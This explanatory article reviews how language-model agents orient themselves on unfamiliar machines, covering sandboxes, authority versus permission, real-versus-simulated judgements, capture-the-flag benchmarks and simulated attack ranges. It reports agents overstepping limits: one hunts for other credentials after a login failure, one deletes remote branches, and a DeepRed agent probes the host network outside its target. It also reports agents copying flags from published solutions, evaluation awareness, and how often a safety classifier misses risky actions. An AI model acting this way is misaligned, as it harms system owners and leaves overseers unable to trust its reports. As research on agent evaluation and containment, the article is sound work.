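# How Well Language Model Agents Orient Themselves in Unfamiliar Computing Environments

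## What an agent has to work out on a computer it has never seen

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly acts through tools and reads the results. People use agents to write and repair software, look after servers and search networks for weaknesses. An agent often starts such a job knowing little about the machine beyond what is in its instructions. Orientation means finding out what the machine holds, what else the agent can reach from it, which of those things it has authority to touch, and whether any of it is real. The last question arises because developers train and test agents on simulated computers that can look much like working ones.

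Poor orientation does more damage as people grant agents more access. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have refused to give its Claude models enough access to take down one of its internal services, but that such access had since become routine.

### The loop

The software around the model is called the harness. It sends the model a text that combines standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model answers with more text, and if that text contains a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The harness has to resend everything because the model is stateless, meaning it retains nothing between calls, as the programmer Simon Willison points out in *How coding agents work*. *Endless Terminals* (2026), a system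 that generates practice tasks for agents, uses something close to the simplest version of this loop. On each turn the model receives its own earlier reasoning and the output of its earlier commands, and it produces either one more command or a signal that it has finished.

The model therefore knows its surroundings only through its instructions and the output of its own actions. General knowledge from training helps it guess about a particular machine, but it needs output to confirm those guesses. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through typed commands, explains that the harness formats what the model reads and manages how much of the history stays in view. Two agents with the same model but different harnesses can thus have different evidence about the same machine.

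Agents also often fail to act on useful information they find. For *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions to tasks in the environments where agents were working, then counted how often agents saw a solution and how often they opened, ran or called it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents saw the solution in 79 to 81% of runs and interacted with it in 37 to 50%. In 97.5% of runs on AppWorld, where agents handle email, calendars and the like through simulated apps, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw a help page describing a command that returns the complete solution, but it called the command in only 0.5%. Some of the gap may be because agents noticed the solution but thought they weren't supposed to use it. The models in this April 2026 study (gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A) were also well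 behind the best of late 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

### Accounts, networks and sandboxes

An operating system, such as Linux or Windows, is the program that runs all the others and controls their access to the disk, the memory and the network. Each program runs under an account, which is an identity with a name and a set of rights. File permissions record which accounts may read, change or run each file. An agent's commands have the rights of the account they run under. If that is an administrator's account, they can read or change nearly everything on the machine.

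A network is a set of computers that can exchange messages. An agent that can send messages to another computer normally still needs a credential, such as a password or a secret key, to do much on it, because that computer has its own accounts.

A container gives a program its own view of files and running programs, but the program shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and has its own kernel, so it usually isolates programs more strongly but takes longer to start. A sandbox is any isolated environment that limits the files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Engineers build sandboxes from containers, virtual machines, or restrictions in the operating system itself.

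As of May 2026, Anthropic used all of these methods. On the claude.ai chat site, Claude runs code in a container on remote servers, where files last for one session. Claude Code, a programming agent on the user's own computer, has a sandbox of operating-system restrictions. The sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, for office work, uses a virtual machine that contains a folder the user chooses and almost nothing else from the host computer.

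In Cowork's original design, the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, and Claude had an ordinary Linux account and "no awareness it was sandboxed". A sandbox can therefore look like any other computer from the inside. The folder in Cowork holds the user's actual documents, so an agent that noticed signs of a virtual machine would be wrong to conclude that nothing there mattered.

### A failing program on an unknown server

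Suppose a small company has a program that compiles a sales report every night, and the program has stopped working. Someone gives an agent an account on the server and asks it to fix the nightly report.

The agent has to work out what is on the computer. It lists the folders, finds the program and reads its log, the running record of what the program has done. The last entry is an error showing that the program could not save the report because the disk was full. The agent searches for large files and finds that a folder named "old exports", which contains nothing newer than two years, takes up most of the disk. Next to the program is a short note from a former employee about which files to keep. An agent may list this note but never open it, and Engländer and colleagues measured this gap between seeing a file and reading it.

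The agent has to work out which other systems it can reach. The program's settings list a database on a second computer and a storage drive that several departments share. The repair might need the database and probably does not need the drive. The agent can learn some of this by reading the settings, but it can learn the rest only by trying to connect, which is itself an action on someone else's machine.

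An agent has to work out what it is authorised to touch. The agent's account can delete the old exports, and deleting them would get the report running within a minute, but the request did not mention deletion. Whoever wrote the request may not know that the folder exists, and the accounts department may need it for an audit.

The agent has to work out whether it is on a live system. The server's name contains the word "staging", which usually marks a copy of a live system used for testing, and the first rows of the database hold customers with names like Test Customer. The server might be such a copy, a test of the agent itself, or a live system with a careless name and leftover test data.

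A careful agent can handle this situation well without resolving every question. It can delete the temporary files that the report program clearly made for its own use, check whether the report now runs, and ask about the old exports, which requires one message and some delay.

### Reachable, permitted, authorised

People often confuse three separate facts about something like the old exports. The folder is reachable if some action by the agent can get to it. Deleting it is permitted if the system's controls allow the deletion, which here depends on the account's rights. Deleting it is authorised if the people in charge have agreed to it. The agent's scope is the set of systems those people have authorised it to act on, regardless of what it can technically reach.

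Software can check whether an agent has permission to do something, but whether it has the authority depends on what people meant, which they seldom spell out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to handle some travel without saying how much it may spend, whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket or who may see the traveller's identity documents. The survey proposes translating such requests into limits that software can enforce, with named resources, allowed operations and ceilings on time and value. It also warns against assuming that an agent may perform an operation just because it is available. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, similarly calls for the agent and user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects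 are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. An action outside that understanding needs new approval even if it seems to be in the user's interest.

Real agents have overstepped their authority on ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes several cases from the company's internal incident log. One agent met a login failure and looked for other credentials instead of asking the user. Another was asked to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a code project, and moved to delete branches on a remote server when the user may have meant only local copies. A third was asked to cancel "my job" and tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have been someone else's. Each agent was trying to finish its task, not pursuing a goal of its own, but it assumed it was allowed to do whatever it was able to attempt.

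Anthropic responded with a classifier, a second model that reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. Its rule is to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In a small sample of 52 real cases of overstepping, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the danger but wrongly took something the user had said or approved earlier as covering the action. So even a model used mainly to judge authority misjudges it fairly often. Leaving the decision to users also carries risk, because Anthropic reports that they paid less attention as permission requests piled up. They accepted about 93% of Claude Code's requests, though many of those may well have deserved approval.

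Permissions can also allow more than the people who set them realise. Anthropic found that an approved internet address made possible actions nobody had intended, and it began to treat a list of approved addresses as permission to use every function available at them.

### Real or simulated

A realism judgement is an agent's conclusion about whether the systems it is using are real or simulated. The judgement can be right or wrong in either kind of environment.

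| | Agent believes it is real | Agent believes it is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment is real** | Correct: the agent has reason to take ordinary care | Mistaken: the agent may do real damage and count it as part of an exercise |
| **Environment is simulated** | Mistaken: nobody outside suffers, but the agent may hold back or stop for no reason | Correct: no direct harm, but the agent may act differently from how it would on a real system |

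Mistaking a real system for a simulated one is the dangerous error. In the example, the agent sees "staging" and "Test Customer", decides that the old exports are dummy data and deletes them, and the company loses records it needed. Claude models have made this error in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that the test environments were not isolated from the internet as intended.

The opposite error, taking a practice network for a live one, does less harm. The agent may wait for approvals that nobody is there to give, or decline a legitimate security exercise, and the test then understates its skill. Testers often want the agent to make this error, because they hope to see how it behaves when it thinks the consequences are real. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines such a test even though the model is correct. In a 2026 post on its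 Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic cautioned that a model may behave differently once it recognises an evaluation, and that simulated deployments never perfectly match real ones.

Both companies ask their models not to rely on their judgement of whether a system is real. OpenAI wants a model to "act as if side effects will manifest in reality" even when it is probably in a simulation, unless its instructions explicitly say otherwise. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, calls it "prudent to behave as if consequences may be real". Taking care is worthwhile whenever the probability that the system is real, multiplied by the harm a careless action would do there, is greater than the effort of taking care. Suppose that losing the exports would mean 40 hours of extra work for the accounts department and that asking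 first takes five minutes. Asking is then worthwhile if there is more than about a 0.2% chance that the server is real, so an agent 99% sure of being in a simulation should still ask. Under OpenAI's exception, however, an agent whose instructions wrongly describe a live system as simulated no longer has to follow the rule, even though its actions have real effects.

The table also simplifies, since many environments are mixed. A practice network may have a working connection to the outside, and a rehearsal server may share a drive with a live one. Anthropic's list of honest mistakes includes an agent taking a shared resource for one that exists only for testing. An agent does better to check whether each drive or database is real than to decide once for the whole environment.

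### Ability, habit and how new a new machine is

Every part of orientation depends on both capability, which is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted. A model may be able to tell a rehearsal server from a live one when asked, yet never check otherwise. When Engländer and colleagues changed only how much reasoning gpt-oss-120b did before acting, the share of Terminal-Bench runs in which it followed up the planted solution rose from 11% to 37%, so the lower figure understated what the model could do. It is just as easy to mistake a lack of skill for restraint. An agent that never leaves its sandbox may be respecting the limits, or it may be unable to get past them, and a more skilled successor would stay inside only if respect for the limits was what held the agent back. Anthropic's defences follow the same distinction, with training, instructions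 and filters shaping what the agent tends to do and barriers around the environment limiting what it can do.

A machine's unfamiliarity is a matter of degree. Language models learn from vast amounts of technical text, including manuals, forum answers and logs, and most Linux servers are laid out in similar ways. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict the exact next state of a Linux terminal, the text window where a user types commands, from the history so far and the keys pressed. The project also uses such models in place of real environments when training other agents, so an agent can practise on a simulated computer. An agent may therefore know most of what there is to know about a type of server before it uses a particular one, but it can't have learned from training facts specific to that server's users, such as that the accounts department needs the old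 exports.

Familiarity can make an agent less observant. On SWE-Bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, Engländer and colleagues gave agents a standard file-editing tool in addition to the command line. The agents solved more tasks but were less likely to follow up a planted solution they had found. The researchers suspect that the agents fell back on habits they had learned with the tool instead of examining their surroundings. Narrower training had a similar effect. A Command A model with extra training on AppWorld tasks solved 44% of them on a single attempt, while one with broader command-line training solved 35%. But the AppWorld-trained model followed up the planted solution in only 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the other. If this pattern holds for stronger models, agents may be least observant on the machines most like the ones they trained on.

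## Capture-the-flag tests on single machines

Much of the evidence on how agents handle unfamiliar computers comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. These are security exercises in which the solver must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, usually by finding and exploiting a deliberate weakness in a program. People wrote them for contests between human teams, and AI researchers adopted them because it is easy to check whether the submitted text matches the flag.

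### How a challenge works

Researchers usually build a CTF benchmark from old contest challenges. They put each challenge, with its description and files, in a sandbox, give the agent a command line and a way to submit an answer, and limit how long the agent can continue. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, allowed three submissions and 200,000 tokens per run (a token is a short chunk of text, often part of a word). Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, allowed three attempts at about $3 each and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. These choices affect the score, so two percentages for the same benchmark may not be comparable.

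Cybench, which appeared in 2024, became one of the standard benchmarks. It has 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions, and its main score is the share that an agent solves without help. Another score gives agents partial credit for completing subtasks, the intermediate steps of a challenge. Cybench also records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, as a rough measure of difficulty.

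Knowing a technique and knowing where to use it are different skills. If a flag sits on a server behind a faulty website, an agent needs to know how such faults work, which it can learn in training. It also needs to orient itself by finding out which programs are running, which of the many files matter and which odd response is a clue. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, sorted agents' steps by purpose across 1,435 attempts. Reconnaissance, or finding out what was there, took 52% of the steps, looking for weaknesses 19% and exploiting them 15%. Agents clearly spend much of a challenge looking around, although step counts don't measure difficulty, since listing a folder is trivial and a single exploit may be very hard.

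The instructions also reduce how much the agent has to find out for itself. They usually identify the target, describe the flag and imply that there is a weakness to find. By contrast, the agent repairing the sales report had to work out what was wrong, and nobody had told it that the answer was on the machine.

### From Cybench to saturation

Many Cybench challenges were too hard for the models of 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 challenges it was tested on, in all ten trials of each. Anthropic left out the other five because of limits in its own infrastructure. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the strongest models. It also corrected some earlier scores after finding that its grading had marked successful submissions as wrong.

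A benchmark can hide real differences between models when they all score near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* attributes some of the confusion over how Mythos Preview compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to such benchmarks. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on CTF challenges and a significant gain on simulated attacks with many steps.

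More recent results are higher still, except on evasion. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026, with results for three categories of single challenges. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

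Even a perfect score depends on the model, harness and budget used. In an August 2026 study, Milner and colleagues ran six strong models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on Cybench. The median model recovered the flag in only 36% of runs. The researchers stopped each attempt at $3 and used one harness with its default settings for every model. In at least one run, the agent could not reach its target. The 36% therefore does not establish a limit on what these models can do.

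### Partial credit on ten virtual machines

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, April 2026) introduces DeepRed, a benchmark designed to measure partial progress towards the flag. It has ten challenges, each a whole virtual machine. The agent works from a second virtual machine, which holds security software and connects to the target over a private network. The instructions describe the job as an authorised security test and give the target's network address and the flag's format. The agent can also search the web, but a filter removes flags and known solutions from the results.

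For each machine, the researchers divided a published solution into checkpoints, such as identifying a service or recovering a password. One language model summarised each run's log, and another judged which checkpoints the agent had reached. Cohen's kappa between the best pair of models and human raters was 0.72, only slightly below the 0.78 between human raters. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

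The team ran each model three times on each machine, with a limit of 60 steps per run.

| Model | Average share of checkpoints reached |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 35% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 22% |
| Devstral 2512 | 21% |
| MiMo-V2 Flash | 20% |
| Palmyra X5 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% |
| Nova-2 Lite v1 | 13% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 12% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 12% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | 5% |

These scores are low, given that the researchers chose machines of low to moderate difficulty. Al-Kaswan and colleagues attribute them mainly to poor planning, not ignorance of the tools. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Some started over several times or repeated commands that had already failed. Agents also rarely saved their findings, although files stayed on their machine throughout the run, so they repeated much of their work.

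Agents averaged 10.1% on the hardest machine, where they had to search for folders that nothing pointed to, and 24.6% on the easiest, where a familiar kind of website flaw led to the rest of the machine. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that agents do well on common patterns and struggle when they have to search broadly and interpret unusual findings. The two hardest machines fit this conclusion, but the rest of the ranking fits it less well. Agents scored slightly lower on two machines with a fairly standard path (14.8% and 15.2%) than on one that the researchers give as an example of unconventional discovery (15.6%). With only ten machines, the pattern is suggestive at best.

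The choice of models matters more for anyone reading the results now. To keep costs down, the researchers excluded any model priced above $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. GPT-5.1 Codex Max came out in late 2025, and the results for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra suggest that newer models would do far better. But those results come from different challenges without the same checkpoints, so they don't show whether unusual discovery is still where agents do worst.

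### Forty targets at once

In an ordinary CTF benchmark, the agent never has to choose a target. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, first published in February 2026) puts 40 faulty web services on one virtual machine and gives agents no list of the services or their faults. A scouting agent maps the machine, and teams of agents then explore what it found. Each team is a chain of short-lived agents, each passing its findings and failed attempts to the next.

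Gemini 3 Pro submitted 11 correct flags, DeepSeek V4 Pro 8, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 7 each, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3.5 5 each. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted no wrong flags, while Gemini 3 Pro submitted 2.

The design tests the choice of targets less than it may seem to. The harness queues every service the scout finds and assigns each one to a separate team, which has its own budget and can work only on that service. It also ends work on a service after enough attempts without a serious finding. Four of the six models got through all 40 services in this way. The harness therefore largely decided when to give up on one target and try another, a decision human contestants have to make themselves.

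Rani and colleagues conclude that stuck agents keep making similar attempts and seldom revise their initial hypothesis. They ran GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 under three settings, which ranged from up to ten agents per service with small budgets to up to four with larger ones. Solved services used an average of 1.2 to 1.9 agents, while unsolved ones used 3.8 to 9.3.

Some of this difference follows from the rules, because a team that never finds the flag keeps receiving new agents until it reaches a limit. When the limit was four, unsuccessful teams used 3.8 or 3.9 agents on average. Stronger evidence for the claim is that extra agents seldom helped. GPT-5.2's solve rate stayed between 55% and 62.5% in all three settings and did not rise consistently with more agents or more money. In the main results, the same model found only 7 flags from 40 services, so "solved" probably means something different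 in the two analyses.

In one successful run, a critic, a separate model that reviews an agent's progress, helped a team that was stuck. Five agents in succession had failed on a service, each narrowing down how it filtered requests. The harness had by then brought in the critic, which suggested approaches that no agent had tried. The sixth agent used one of them and got the flag. Models may also be getting better at changing their approach without a critic. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) describes Claude Opus 4 as markedly more willing than earlier models to switch approaches when one fails.

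### Remembered, copied and exposed flags

Solutions to old challenges are widely available online, so they are probably in training data. An agent that remembers a solution doesn't need to orient itself, so high scores on reused challenges could be weak evidence that it can.

Lee and colleagues compared a reused benchmark with ongoing contests whose solutions nobody had published. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones. Public ratings suggest that the contests were about equally difficult overall, but the ratings are coarse, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether memorized solutions or differences in difficulty explain the gap. When they told agents not to use prior knowledge of a challenge, the share solved fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This drop is weak evidence of memorization, because an instruction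 cannot erase what a model has memorized and may discourage it from using legitimate knowledge.

Looking up the answer had a clearer effect. When the researchers gave an agent web search, its score on the old challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to use existing solutions, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag itself. One agent found the benchmark's published data, which included every flag.

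Asking for the flags without supplying the challenge files tests memory more directly. *Reveree*, a September 2026 study of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), did this with two sets of challenges. Without the files, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4% of the easier set, equivalent to two of its 27 challenges, and for almost none of the harder set. As an agent with the files, it solved 92.6% of the easier set and 48.3% of the harder one. Exact recall therefore explains little of its success, though the model could still have remembered how to solve a challenge without remembering the flag.

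Milner and colleagues examined how agents obtained 1,056 flags on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. Two models from different companies used records of each run to judge whether the agent had attacked the target before obtaining the flag. The researchers report that agents had done so for 72.9% of the flags. Human reviewers confirmed that agents had derived another 10.9% by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, and on Cybench this share was 31%. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 runs without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the judgements that an attack was genuine and 86.7% of the judgements that no attack had taken place.

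Only 17 of the unsupported flags involved recall or an outside source, while in 151 cases the agent read a flag that was exposed in the environment. An exposed flag is a flaw in a test of attack skill, but finding one can count in the agent's favour when measuring orientation, because an agent that looks around and notices the answer has understood its surroundings quite well.

Results from contests with new challenges also suggest that memory does not generally explain agents' success. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite competitions, including one of the hardest of the year, where it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human participants. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, describe another event where the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. A command line gives an agent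 little or no access to the other three. One involved about eight gigabytes of data that the organisers had to hand out physically, another was a video game on a physical console, and the third required talking the organisers into something in person.

### Rewritten challenges

Honarvar and colleagues dealt with memory differently, by changing the challenges themselves. They started with 16 challenges written in Python, 14 from the InterCode benchmark and 2 from Cybench, and produced 23 altered versions of each. The alterations changed how a program looked but not what it did, so the original solution still worked. They tested nine models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, some at two levels of reasoning. Each version received 1,040 attempts across all the challenges and models.

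| Change to the program | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for everything | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments added | 97.0% |
| Redundant loops added | 88.5% |
| Redundant loops, conditions, functions and comments combined | 64.0% |
| The same combination, plus new names | 55.7% |
| Code compressed and its text encrypted | 28.4% |

The starting score is high because the researchers picked challenges that earlier models could already solve. The new names barely hurt the agents' performance, which suggests that they weren't relying on recognising familiar names. Performance dropped sharply when the program became hard to read, which suggests that the agents were reading the code, since they could still have submitted any flags they remembered. A remembered method may still have told them what to look for.

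The drops mostly reflect how much work the agents had to do. The agent reached the token limit in 97.9% of failures and used up its three submissions on wrong flags in only 1.1%. With the combined changes, command-line tool calls nearly doubled, from 4,440 to 8,776, and many of the extra calls were to search for keywords or read small parts of long files. Adding clutter made a program harder to navigate, much as a real project is harder to navigate than a puzzle. A higher token limit might well have made the drops smaller.

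### Notes and summaries

If agents spend half their steps on reconnaissance, giving them a summary of the environment at the start should help, for example a list of the important files, running programs and available tools. This could save at most about half the steps, and probably much less, because reconnaissance includes testing how a target responds, which a list of files does not cover.

In three of Honarvar and colleagues' challenges, agents received an extreme form of such help. The instructions said or hinted that the agent only had to run the supplied program, perhaps with some input. Agents solved these challenges almost every time in every version, even when the code was compressed and encrypted. They often didn't try to decipher the code, because they didn't need to understand it once they knew which file to run.

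Telling agents to keep notes has had mixed results. *Reveree* tested instructions to maintain a running record of established facts and open hypotheses. On the harder set of challenges, the solve rate rose from 48.3% to 55.2% for Opus 4.7 and from 27.6% to 31.0% for GPT-5.3 Codex, but fell from 39.0% to 33.9% for GPT-5 and from 33.9% to 27.1% for GPT-5.4. The harness did not check that agents kept the record properly, so the study measures the effect of asking for notes more than the value of good ones.

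An accurate summary from someone else would save the agent the work of writing one, but the agent would still have to use it. In Engländer and colleagues' study, agents on Terminal-Bench often saw a complete solution and did nothing with it. Agents may be more likely to use a summary if it appears in the instructions at the start of a task, which probably get more attention than a file the agent happens to list.

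### What a flag shows about orientation

An agent that gets the flag from the target has found one route through the machine, but it may have ignored nearly everything else there. That is fine in a contest but would be worrying in someone repairing a server. *Reveree* measured how much agents skip by dividing reverse engineering into eight stages, from a first look at the file to submitting the flag, and counting how many each agent reached. Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate of nine models, at 62.4%, but reached only 56.3% of the stages on average, because agents can miss stages and still get the flag.

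A missing flag can be just as misleading, because an agent may understand a program and still fail to solve it. GPT-5.3 Codex reached the largest share of stages (62.1%) but had the lowest solve rate (44.7%). In 98% of its failures, it gave up before its budget ran out. It seems to have understood the programs about as well as the other models but to have been worse at turning that understanding into an answer.

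Capturing a flag shows even less about whether an agent can work out what it is authorized to attack, because the instructions usually specify the target. In one DeepRed run, the target machine shut down and the agent continued on the computer hosting the experiment. It scanned the local network and began probing other systems before the researchers noticed and stopped it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure of their infrastructure, but the agent also went beyond the one address in its instructions, and the checkpoints could not record that.

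Milner and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to a Cybench target. The model failed to find the challenge on the local network, then found the organisers' published solution online and took the flag from there. Ordinary scoring checks only the flag, so it counts this as a success. On a real job, the useful response would have been to report that the target was missing, but this scoring gives no credit for doing so.

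## Simulated company networks

An intruder who gets into one computer on a company's network usually wants something on another. Researchers study this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines for attack and defence exercises. The agent typically starts at the edge of the network with a goal, such as copying data from a protected database, and has to find its own way from machine to machine.

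### What many machines add

An agent on a single machine can list the folders and see most of what is there. On a network, it can see only the machines (hosts) it can reach from its current position. Companies usually divide their networks into subnets, groups of computers that exchange messages freely with each other but connect to other groups through only a few machines. Taking over one of those machines may reveal a subnet the agent didn't know about, so its map of the network may stay incomplete until late in the run.

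The agent also has more to remember. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated penetration testing (authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses), describes coordination across machines as the main difficulty. The agent must track its rights on each machine and the credentials it has found, and use each gain to reach the next machine. A password found in the first hour may open a machine that the agent discovers only in the tenth, but the agent can't use it if the harness has dropped that part of the history by then.

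Following a wrong lead also wastes more effort in a range than in an ordinary CTF challenge, where the flag is known to be somewhere on the target. Most machines in a range may be dead ends, and the agent has to decide when to leave one before establishing whether it matters.

### The arithmetic of long paths

If an agent completes each step with probability *p* and a path has *n* steps, it completes the whole path with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that is 95% reliable per step completes a 30-step path about 21% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable completes it about 74% of the time. A modest improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in performance on a simulated network.

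The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that one failure ends the run. In practice, an agent can usually retry a failed step. If it gets a second try at every step, also with a 95% chance of success, its chance of failing a step falls to 0.25%, and it completes the path about 93% of the time.

That figure is too optimistic, because retries are rarely independent of first attempts. An agent that lacks the knowledge for a step will probably fail it again, and Rani and colleagues found that sending new agents to a stuck team seldom helped. Suppose two of the five percentage points of failure come from steps the agent cannot do at all, and the other three from bad luck. Unlimited retries would remove only the bad luck, and the agent would complete the path about 55% of the time. The agent also has to notice that something went wrong before it can retry, and it can't undo some mistakes,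 such as crashing the only machine that connects two subnets.

### Abstract actions instead of raw commands

In early 2025, agents failed on networks largely because they could not carry out the individual steps. *Incalmo* (2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, tested models on ten simulated networks, including one based on the data breach at the credit agency Equifax. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to Campus Technology's *Research* (2025). When the models had to write raw commands, none completed an attack on any of the networks, according to Anthropic, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied out even a single file.

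The researchers then put a layer of software between the model and the network. The model chose a general action, such as scanning a subnet or moving to another machine, and the layer carried it out. With this help, models succeeded on nine of the ten networks, which had 25 to 50 hosts, but the success was often partial. Lead researcher Brian Singer said in comments published by CIO Dive that models had, for example, copied out some of the sensitive data, and that it was unclear how well the method would work on other networks.

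In one run on the Equifax network, Claude Sonnet 4 took over a web server that turned out to be a dead end. It found another way in and then worked through the network's 48 databases one after another. The model could evidently follow a plan and recover from a setback once it no longer had to get every command right. But the layer that produced the commands also gave the model a menu of actions worth trying, so it probably did some of the orientation for the model.

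Stronger models need this help less. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, April 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on eight networks from the Carnegie Mellon collection, giving it a command line, standard security tools and an hour on each network. The model captured 67 of 164 flags, including every flag on the four small and medium-sized networks.

### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company in 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. TechInformed describes the network as having four subnets and about 20 hosts. It says the steps are checkpoints along a largely sequential path.

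In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of its 10 runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a month later, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In summer 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts. Moonshot later released the model's weights, so other people can run it on their own computers.

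| Model | Tested or compared | Average progress, out of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | Summer 2026 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Summer 2026 | 17 |
| Leading US models | Summer 2026 | 28.5 |

The two agencies considered GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. By average progress, Kimi K3 was well ahead of GLM-5.2 and about level with Opus 4.6, the second-best model in AISI's April results. Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models of the summer. The steps are not equal units of work, so completing 17 steps rather than 28.5 does not make a model 60% as capable.

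These results also fit poorly with a constant chance of failure at every step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run, Mythos Preview, which finished 30% of its runs, would average about 18 steps, and Kimi K3, which finished 10%, would average about 12. They actually averaged 22 and 17, which makes sense if the last steps are the hardest. TechInformed reports that later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. With only ten runs per model, chance could also account for much of the difference.

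Completion rates also depend on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. AISI expected that a larger budget would have raised the model's score.

Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months by February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

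### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) newest results, from December 1, 2026, are on a much harder range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no planted route to the goal. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

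The agent started on a computer connected to the network, but it had no network credentials. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the agent's only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. It had to work out everything else, including whether there was a way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes its headline from the fastest run, which lasted 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

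The two Astra models' behavior is at least as relevant to orientation as their win rate. They formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. The much cheaper and weaker models on DeepRed's single machines, by contrast, tended to get lost.

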